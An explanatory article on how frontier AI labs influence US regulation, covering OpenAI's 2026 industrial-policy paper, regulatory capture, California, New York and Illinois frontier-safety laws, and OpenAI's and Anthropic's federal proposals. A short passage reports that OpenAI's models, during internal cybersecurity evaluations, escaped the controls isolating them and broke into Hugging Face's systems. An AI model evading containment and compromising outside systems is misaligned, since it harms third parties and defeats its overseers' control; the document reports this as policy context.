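# How Frontier AI Companies Shape Regulation and the Institutions That Interpret AI

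## What does it mean for an AI company to take part in governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, official tests and voluntary promises that shape how companies build and release artificial intelligence. In the United States, much of the debate concerns frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish the most detailed policy proposals. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also develop advanced models and deal with governments, sometimes in different ways.

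A frontier lab can draft a bill and send it to Congress, lobby against someone else's bill, give government testers an unreleased model, adopt a corporate charter that names a public purpose, or pay economists to study how AI affects jobs. Companies in other industries do most of these things too. But AI companies hold an unusually large share of the relevant knowledge, so officials who want to regulate the labs often have to learn from them first.

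### OpenAI's April 2026 paper

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper about preparing for superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes superintelligence as the point at which AI systems outperform the smartest humans. OpenAI's newsletter *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the paper. Eleven of the ideas concern the economy, including a national fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, a shift in taxation towards capital, and benefits that follow workers from job to job. The other nine concern risk and accountability, including incident reports, plans for containing a dangerous model, and legal limits on how governments use AI.

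Three of those nine ideas directly concern how the labs would be accountable to outsiders. OpenAI's summary calls for auditing standards, a network of auditors, and preparation for a future in which "a narrow set of highly capable models" that pose national security risks requires audits before and after release. The summary also proposes to "encourage" frontier companies to adopt "governance structures that embed public-interest accountability". (Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are already public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.) The third idea is to develop "tools and markets for detecting and preventing AI misuse" in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It is one of a wider set of proposals for safety markets, in which private auditors, evaluators or insurers compete to check or price the risks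 of AI systems.

The verbs in these lines, "encourage", "develop" and "prepare for", leave open who would have to do what, and by when, so a company could endorse all three ideas while opposing any particular audit bill. OpenAI described the whole list as "intentionally early and exploratory", which is fair for a discussion paper but makes the list weak evidence of what the company would accept in a statute.

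Critics pointed instead to OpenAI's record. In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' Is a Policymercial*, published two days after the release, Eryk Salvaggio compared the paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that called for third-party audits, incident reports and safety protocols before deployment. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, went further and called the paper reputation management by a company that fights oversight where it matters. The record supports suspicion but doesn't prove it. SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to liability for catastrophic harms, so OpenAI could have opposed the bill without objecting to audits. Later in 2026, OpenAI endorsed a specific measure that would require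 third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

When OpenAI announced the paper in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it also opened an inbox for comments, offered grants and fellowships for work that builds on the paper's ideas, and promised discussions at the OpenAI Workshop, a new venue in Washington.

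So in a single release, OpenAI both proposed rules and supported people who interpret AI for everyone else. Anthropic does both as well. Its *Policy* page presents an Advanced AI Framework, a set of obligations the company wants governments to place on developers of the most capable models, alongside a programme that funds independent researchers to study AI's economic effects. The two activities can reinforce each other. Under an audit law, someone has to decide what a good audit is, so a lab that both drafts the law and funds research on auditing can influence the requirement and how it is interpreted. This does not prove wrongdoing, but counting only meetings with legislators misses a good part of a lab's influence.

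### Where a rule stops, and who explains AI

Every proposed rule has a policy perimeter, the boundary between what it covers and what it leaves out. The perimeter includes which developers, models and risks the rule covers, and what remedies follow a breach. For example, OpenAI's *AI policy window* argues that frontier safety requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to startups, small developers and researchers who work far from the frontier. This is a frontier-only rule, one that binds only the few developers above some level of computing power, revenue or capability.

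A threshold set there puts the burden on OpenAI itself, and the safety case for it is simple, since the most capable models can do the most damage. Nemitz is unpersuaded. He notes that the April paper pairs "stronger controls" for certain models with "a vibrant ecosystem of less powerful systems", and he suspects a regulatory moat, meaning requirements that only rich incumbents can afford to meet. His objection is weaker for a small firm below the threshold, which has no audit to pay for, than for a firm approaching it, which would have to take on the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

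The choice of which risks a law covers matters as much as the choice of which firms it covers. A law about catastrophic misuse can strictly regulate a lab's work on biological weapons risks but not the lab's effects on hiring or children. The choice of risks can also limit other lawmakers. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports having a comprehensive federal framework preempt, or override, state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks." The definition of those risks would then also determine what states could still regulate.

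An epistemic institution is a body whose judgements others rely on to know what AI does. Universities, think tanks, private evaluators and government offices can fill that role. One such office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Few members of Congress could work out for themselves whether a new model would help someone break into a power grid, but CAISI's staff can run tests, and Congress can rely on what they find.

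Labs partly determine what CAISI can find. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreements that allow the government to evaluate models before public release and assess them afterwards. OpenAI describes its agreement as voluntary, and it wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. Anthropic has argued for well-funded teams at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. A lab can therefore strengthen an epistemic institution without giving it a grant, either by providing access to models or by asking Congress to give the institution money and authority.

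### Why governments need the companies, and what the companies gain

A lab knows what data went into a model, how the model behaved before its engineers added safeguards, which tests it failed and how customers use it. Outsiders can study the released product, but they learn much of the rest only if the company tells them or the law compels it to. Anthropic says it has "a front-row seat" to the technology and that the industry alone should not govern the technology. OpenAI's stated reasons for engaging with governments include helping policymakers understand its technology and shaping policy.

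Public agencies also need specialists to interpret the information they get, and they compete for those specialists with the companies they oversee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private audits of the labs, partly so that society would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson also cites research on how agencies that lack expertise and resources turn to experts in the regulated industry. But he concludes that legislatures should mostly refrain from writing technology-specific statutes and leave AI to general law, such as the law of fraud and of compensation for harm. Courts can at least compel a company to produce documents, but they usually do so after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a catastrophe.

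When legislators need technical answers from AI labs, the labs can gain influence over the rules. Suppose a legislature wants to require audits only for models that could help an amateur make a pathogen. Someone has to determine which test measures that ability, what score counts as dangerous, and how long an audit would take. The labs have run such tests, some on models nobody else has seen, so they will probably have an answer first. Legislators may adopt it because it is right, because no one has offered another, or because checking it would take a year. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

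OpenAI's response to a real incident has some of the same features. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI investigated, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* used the findings to argue for stronger security standards across the industry. The same company ran the models, examined what had gone wrong and proposed the remedy. METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation in August, which gave policymakers a second account. Without one, they would have found it hard to judge whether the proposed standards addressed what had gone wrong.

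AI companies and governments depend on each other. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists things that no private firm can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and government expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A lab may know that its model answers questions about a toxin without knowing which answers would matter to an actual weapons programme. Governments can therefore bargain with these resources as well as with their power to legislate.

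### Regulatory capture and its neighbours

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The classic source is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler concluded, in a passage Dickinson quotes, that an industry usually obtains the regulation it lives under, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that the state can do things for a firm that the firm can't do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out of a market or holding up prices, so firms offer votes and money to have those powers used on their behalf. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Dickinson adds that the public seldom stops them because each firm stands to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each citizen loses too little to organise against it.

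On Stigler's account almost any regulation that suits an industry starts to look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), asked for more. By their standard, a person who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
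3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

When a frontier lab asks for a rule and then profits from it, this test counts that as capture only if the rule also serves the public worse than the likely alternative. A weak law isn't enough to show capture, because legislators might have weakened it on their own, for example out of fear that China would overtake American companies. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, which is a reason to repeal the rule. In weak capture, the industry has skewed a rule in its favor but the rule still does more good than harm, which is a reason to repair it.

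The first requirement causes most of the trouble in AI. Nemitz and Dickinson both accuse large technology companies of shaping the rules in their own favor, but they would want nearly opposite remedies. Nemitz thinks the public needs binding oversight, so his main evidence is bills and codes that the companies killed or weakened. Dickinson thinks stable general law and open competition serve the public interest, and he worries about the statutes that pass, because incumbents will help to write them. Nemitz could therefore see an audit law as a victory over capture while Dickinson sees the same law as an example of it. Whether the labs' conduct meets the full test is a separate question, and answering it requires first saying which view of the public interest applies.

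Ordinary lobbying is an activity, whereas capture is a result. A company that tells a senator that a reporting deadline is unworkable is lobbying, and it may be right. Lobbying can fail, and it can improve a rule. Even when a company spends heavily and wins, that does not prove the public lost.

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a subtler route, which she called information capture. An American agency that writes a rule generally has to consider the significant comments it receives, and the procedure doesn't require commenters to be brief. Companies with large technical staffs can, without lying or bribing anyone, submit so much detailed material that officials struggle to process it and groups with fewer resources drop out. A large volume of technical submissions on how to measure a model's capabilities would fit her description well. The labs can also gain power over a regulator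 by withholding decisive facts. Disclosure helps with that problem but can make information overload worse.

Cultural capture, a term from James Kwak's chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume, works by shaping how regulators see the world. Kwak's subject was financial regulation in the years before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt an industry's positions when they see its people as part of their own group, regard them as having higher status, or move in the same social networks. An AI official who spends every week with lab staff might, in good faith, come to treat the risks that the labs discuss as the serious ones. Cultural capture fits poorly with the demand for proof of intent, since no one has to plan it. It is also very hard to detect, because an official won over socially behaves much like one persuaded by a good argument.

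### US policy from 2023 to December 2026

Federal policy has changed direction twice since 2023. The Trump administration first rescinded the Biden administration's AI orders and then, in 2026, turned towards testing models before release. CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI* attributes the second turn to the security risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and perhaps also to the approach of the November midterm elections. The main steps, with those of the states, are these:

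- **July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **October–November 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department announces an AI Safety Institute.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the institute.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
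- **January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department turns the institute into CAISI.
- **July 2025:** The Senate removes a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws, and New York enacts the RAISE Act, its own frontier safety law.
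- **April 2026:** OpenAI publishes "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age".
- **May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **June 2026:** A new White House order on AI innovation and security, a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and OpenAI's federal blueprint all appear around the same week, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 joins the California and New York laws as a model for OpenAI's plan.
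- **July 2026:** OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **Second half of 2026:** OpenAI endorses compulsory independent audits and publishes the second part of its blueprint.
- **October 2026:** VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that the leading AI companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves.
- **December 2026:** Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI.

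## Which rules do the labs propose, and who would have to obey them?

The rules frontier labs propose would bind the labs themselves and few others. Three states already have laws of this kind, and in June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal one. The plans differ most over what should happen when outside testers consider a model dangerous. OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release it, but Anthropic wants the government to have some way to block or deter the release.

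### From a 2023 paper to three state laws

The idea of a frontier-only rule owes much to "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It proposed safety standards for these models, more visibility for regulators and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee that May. It would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences.

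Dangerous abilities are hard to define in law, because a developer needs to know before training a model whether the law will apply. Lawmakers have therefore used computing power as a stand-in. They usually measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer, and the total for a training run roughly indicates a model's scale. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047 combined that threshold with a training cost of over $100 million. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected partly that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, still singles out the largest models.

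SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute from later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

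Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model, and regularly tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

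The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model has to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also has to do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
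- by escaping the control of its developer or user

On that wording, a criminal gang that personally directs a model through a two-billion-dollar hack falls outside the definition.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York adopted them late. As introduced, RAISE set a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute instead of a revenue threshold, and Governor Hochul did not sign the final amendments until 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though important differences remain.

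| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Ownership disclosure in January 2027, safety framework and audit in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
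| Disclosure of major owners to the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

New York set up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so its requirements could grow without a new statute. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), and a bill before the New York State Senate (2026) would add third-party verification in New York. People harmed by a model can't sue under either state's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, while Wilson Sonsini explains that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

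The Illinois auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not determine whether a model is safe. All three states let each large developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capability, then fine it for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises little therefore has less to fear from an auditor than one that promises a lot. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem somewhat, because rivals, journalists and legislators can see how little a company has promised.

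The state laws set a high bar for incident reports, and OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might not meet it. Under these laws, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The laws exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A break-in that injures no one and costs far less than $1 billion could qualify only under the deception clause, and whether a cybersecurity evaluation fits the exclusion is open to dispute. OpenAI has since proposed filling part of this gap. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that a company should promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems its models break into during development or testing.

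### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework

OpenAI's federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated 2 June. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework (2026) eight days later. Both concentrate on catastrophic risks, including operators' loss of control over an AI system. OpenAI gives special weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's framework is automated research and development.

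| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No figure. Federal testing for "the most capable" models and yearly audits for "large frontier developers" | More than 10^25 training FLOP, plus either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI R&D |
| Named risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; progress towards recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated R&D that could accelerate or amplify those risks |
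| Evaluator | CAISI before release, once it has the capacity; private auditors every year; CAISI-certified assessors periodically | At least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment; a government agency could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators |
| Power to block release | None | Several options, including fines, bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
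| Liability | Accountability for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbors" | Compliance brings no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability |
| Preemption | Congress overrides state laws on the same frontier safety risks once the federal framework is in place | Congress overrides state law only if the federal regime at least matches the framework's strongest measures, and only for specific functions |

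Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would first give CAISI money, staff and legal authority. Developers of the most capable models would then have to submit them for testing before public release. CAISI would examine what each model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer could reject the recommendations and release the model, provided it published the findings and its response. It could also release the model without penalty if CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to finish in time. OpenAI's reasons include avoiding a "single institutional gatekeeper" and protecting iterative deployment, the practice of releasing improved versions in steps. The plan differs greatly from the licensing agency that Altman recommended in 2023.

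Anthropic's proposal would rely more on outside evaluators. A developer would publish an overall risk report at least every six months. It would also publish a system card, which describes tests and their results, when it released a model that was materially more capable or less well protected than its predecessors. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish its own view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly. A government agency could act if documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

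The framework offers legislators several ways to limit that agency. They could require it to go to court before imposing a penalty, with a fast track for imminent dangers. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The second limit would guard against political favouritism, but the agency could not stop a dangerous model if the developer and the evaluator had both missed the danger.

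In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a firmer line than the framework. He argues that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and block or reverse their release if they fall short of high safety standards. Amodei says transparency laws suited 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thinks that changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks. The framework offers several versions of the blocking power and says policymakers could start with a lighter one. It also doesn't require the outside review to finish before a release, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers until the aviation regulator has certified it. OpenAI's plan is stricter on timing because it requires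 a government test before release, but Anthropic's allows stronger action after a bad result.

OpenAI changed its position somewhat during the summer. In a September article, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and for governments to set safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills in Congress that materially raised safety requirements, even if it would have designed them differently. The article doesn't propose giving CAISI a veto.

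Anthropic's and OpenAI's liability clauses look similar but could produce different results in court. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, offers one example of a safe harbour. As introduced, it would protect a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not make it liable. Anthropic's wording rules out a federal law that would limit state claims in this way. OpenAI's opposition to "blanket" safe harbours leaves room for narrower ones, and the blueprint doesn't say how careful a developer would have to be.

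Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published less detailed plans, so their positions can only be inferred from earlier statements and conduct. Microsoft called in 2023 for licensing the developers of highly capable models. Google told the White House in 2025 that responsibility should fall on whoever controls a given step, which often means the company that deploys a model rather than the one that built it. That summer the European Union asked developers to sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach, while Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models, but Meta was not part of those agreements. All of this predates the June 2026 plans, so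 it is weak evidence of how the four companies would respond to a federal power to block releases.

### Three companies, two tests

SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both combine compute thresholds with financial ones, which can produce surprising results. Three hypothetical companies, all working in California, show how.

**Company A** has trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and earns $600 million a year, all of it from AI. It is not a frontier developer under SB 53, whatever its revenue, because its model used less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Anthropic's framework sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the revenue threshold at $500 million. Company A exceeds both, so every obligation in the framework would apply.

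**Company B** has used 2×10^26 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as Company A. It has $200 million in revenue and spends $400 million a year on AI research and development. SB 53 treats it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has to publish basic facts about its models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need a safety framework. Anthropic's framework doesn't apply to it at all, because it exceeds the compute threshold but neither of the financial ones. Company B would count as a large developer under SB 53 if it belonged to a corporate group with revenue above $500 million, because California includes affiliates' revenue.

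**Company C** uses another firm's model to screen job applicants. Neither test covers it because it hasn't trained a model, even if its software wrongly rejects thousands of people. The underlying model's developer might have duties under both tests, but those would concern catastrophic risk, not hiring. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to Company C. Lightly fine-tuning a downloaded model probably wouldn't bring the company under SB 53 either, since the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

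| | SB 53 | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Company A (3×10^25 FLOP, $600 million revenue) | Outside | Full obligations |
| Company B (2×10^26 FLOP, $200 million revenue, $400 million R&D) | Lighter duties | Outside |
| Company C (screens applicants with another firm's model) | Outside | Outside |

OpenAI's blueprint contains no numbers, so it can't be applied to these companies in the same way. If Congress used the thresholds in the state laws that OpenAI wants it to build on, the results would match those for SB 53. If Congress instead defined "the most capable" models by testing them, Company B might face a federal evaluation, and Company A might too if its engineers were unusually efficient.

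In practice, the state thresholds cover very few firms. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That estimate warrants some caution, because the same article says that no current model reaches the compute threshold, which would mean the law covers almost no companies.

### The case for narrow rules

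A narrow rule lets scarce regulators focus on the systems whose failure could kill the most people. An agency with 50 experts can study six companies closely, but it could do little more than collect forms from 6,000. The companies above the thresholds can also afford to comply, while university laboratories and start-ups are exempt. Lehane adds that most open models, which anyone can download and run, compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He warns against turning frontier safety policy into a restriction on them.

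The argument gets weaker with time. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and engineers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If their methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3×10^25 next year, well under California's threshold, and less than Anthropic's 10^25 in a little over two years. Lehane himself expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. A rule that covers only the few leaders would then miss many models as capable as the ones that prompted it.

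The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense than one based on training cost, and it wants an agency to review the criteria at least annually. A capability threshold would still cover dangerous models if they became cheaper to train, but regulators would have to test models from companies that currently have no contact with them.

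### What a narrow perimeter leaves out

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. Khan calls the blueprint's narrow definition of safety its most consequential framing choice. The definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and consumer harms, although these drive most AI regulation and create continuing costs for companies that sell AI products. Khan considers the choice defensible, because catastrophic risks are real, but also convenient for the companies.

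The developer obligations in Anthropic's framework cover four catastrophic risks and also contain no duties for employers, banks or hospitals that use AI to make decisions about people. Neither company's plan deals with copyright, so a developer could comply fully while writers and artists were suing it over training data. The European Union's AI Act is broader. It classifies AI for screening job applicants as high-risk and places duties on both the supplier and the employer.

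A company can leave a subject out of one proposal and support rules on it elsewhere. OpenAI endorsed a California bill, SB 1119, that would require risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. OpenAI would also leave youth protection to the states. Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement alongside its safety proposal. Anthropic's preemption clause would preserve state-law claims outside the functions Congress chose to take over. The narrow scope of their safety proposals is poor evidence that either lab opposes all rules on present harms. But legislators who adopt either company's frontier safety plan will still have to write the rules for Company C themselves.

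The other main objection is that fixed compliance costs would create the regulatory moat that Nemitz suspects. Suppose a safety framework, an annual audit and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million, and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. California's maximum fine is also fixed, at $1 million. It equals 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.01% of the larger one's, so it deters the biggest developers least. Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties with global revenue would correct this.

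Khan compares OpenAI's audits and tests to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier tier. OpenAI doesn't specify the threshold or who would pay, and both affect whether the requirements would keep anyone out. A company that can train a frontier model can probably afford the direct costs. SB 1047's threshold combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of over $100 million, so $10 million in compliance costs would be less than a tenth of the cost of one such training run. Delay could hurt newcomers more, because a company with only one product has nothing to sell while it waits for a test, whereas an incumbent can keep selling its older models. OpenAI's deadline for CAISI would reduce that harm, but it would also let untested models through.

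Under Anthropic's spending test, a laboratory with no products and $2 billion in annual research spending would have to meet all the obligations Anthropic proposes once it passed 10^25 FLOP. Under SB 53, it would have only the lighter duties, and only after passing 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's approach makes sense if the danger lies in the model, which someone could steal or misuse before the company had sold anything. It would also impose costs on a potential rival to Anthropic before that rival had any revenue.

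### Rules that depend on missing measurements

Khan found that the most important parts of OpenAI's blueprint depend on measurements that don't yet exist. There is no accepted way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. Even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, experts haven't agreed on evaluation methods. OpenAI acknowledges the problem for recursive self-improvement and wants CAISI to develop methods with the labs and others. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark will determine what counts as dangerous, so the labs could influence the content of the law long after Congress passes it.

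The blueprint also leaves some key terms undefined, including "severe risk", which the rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident. Congress could avoid part of that problem by copying California's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but California has no measure of recursive self-improvement to copy.

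The missing measurements also affect CAISI's deadline. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100 million a year for the agency, according to Khan, who expects the main shortage to be expert staff, whom the labs can pay more. If several companies submitted models in the same month, CAISI would run late and the developers could release their models untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would delay developers by some weeks, but it would also reduce any advantage they might gain from an underfunded evaluator.

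The order of events matters most for preemption. Congress can override state laws in a single vote, but the tests, the definitions and the pool of qualified assessors will take years to build. If the override came first, California could lose a working law before the federal replacement could function. OpenAI proposes preempting state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean when Congress passes the law or when CAISI can carry it out. Khan's warning applies fully only if it means when Congress passes the law.

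Anthropic's proposal has a similar problem. It also covers the risks of loss of control and automated research, and it would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months, although Anthropic concedes that a mature group of such evaluators doesn't yet exist. The proposal's numerical trigger would work immediately, and evaluators could at least publish their reasoning while their methods improved. The power to block a release would be harder to use, because a court would need an agreed way to distinguish a significant risk of catastrophe from a tolerable one.

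## Do the labs want states, Washington or the industry to write the rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to write the main rules for frontier models, but they disagree about how much state law those rules should override. OpenAI has sought a single national standard since at least March 2025, at first mainly to escape state regulation. Anthropic would let federal law override state law only as part of a strong federal regime. Congress has not passed such a law, so both companies have meanwhile supported state laws and signed voluntary commitments.

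### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify in a federal law which kinds of state law it overrides. If Congress doesn't, courts decide whether a company could obey both laws, whether the state law would obstruct the federal one, or whether federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

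A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a ceiling stops them from demanding more. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but under a ceiling developers would have 15 days there too. If Congress chose 72 hours instead, New York's deadline would initially stay the same either way, but the state could later shorten it to 24 hours only under a floor.

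A ceiling therefore harms the public most when the federal rule is weak or Congress is slow to update it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made this point at a debate on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes his objection to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) suggested that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

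Floors also lead to arguments over which law is more protective. For example, a state might allow 15 days for a report when federal law allows only 72 hours, but apply its rule to companies that the federal law doesn't cover.

### How OpenAI's position changed

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government on security and get relief from state rules in return. This would have removed binding state rules without adding binding federal ones. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that complying with a patchwork of laws would help China catch up. Google also wanted to prevent a patchwork and asked for federal legislation to do so.

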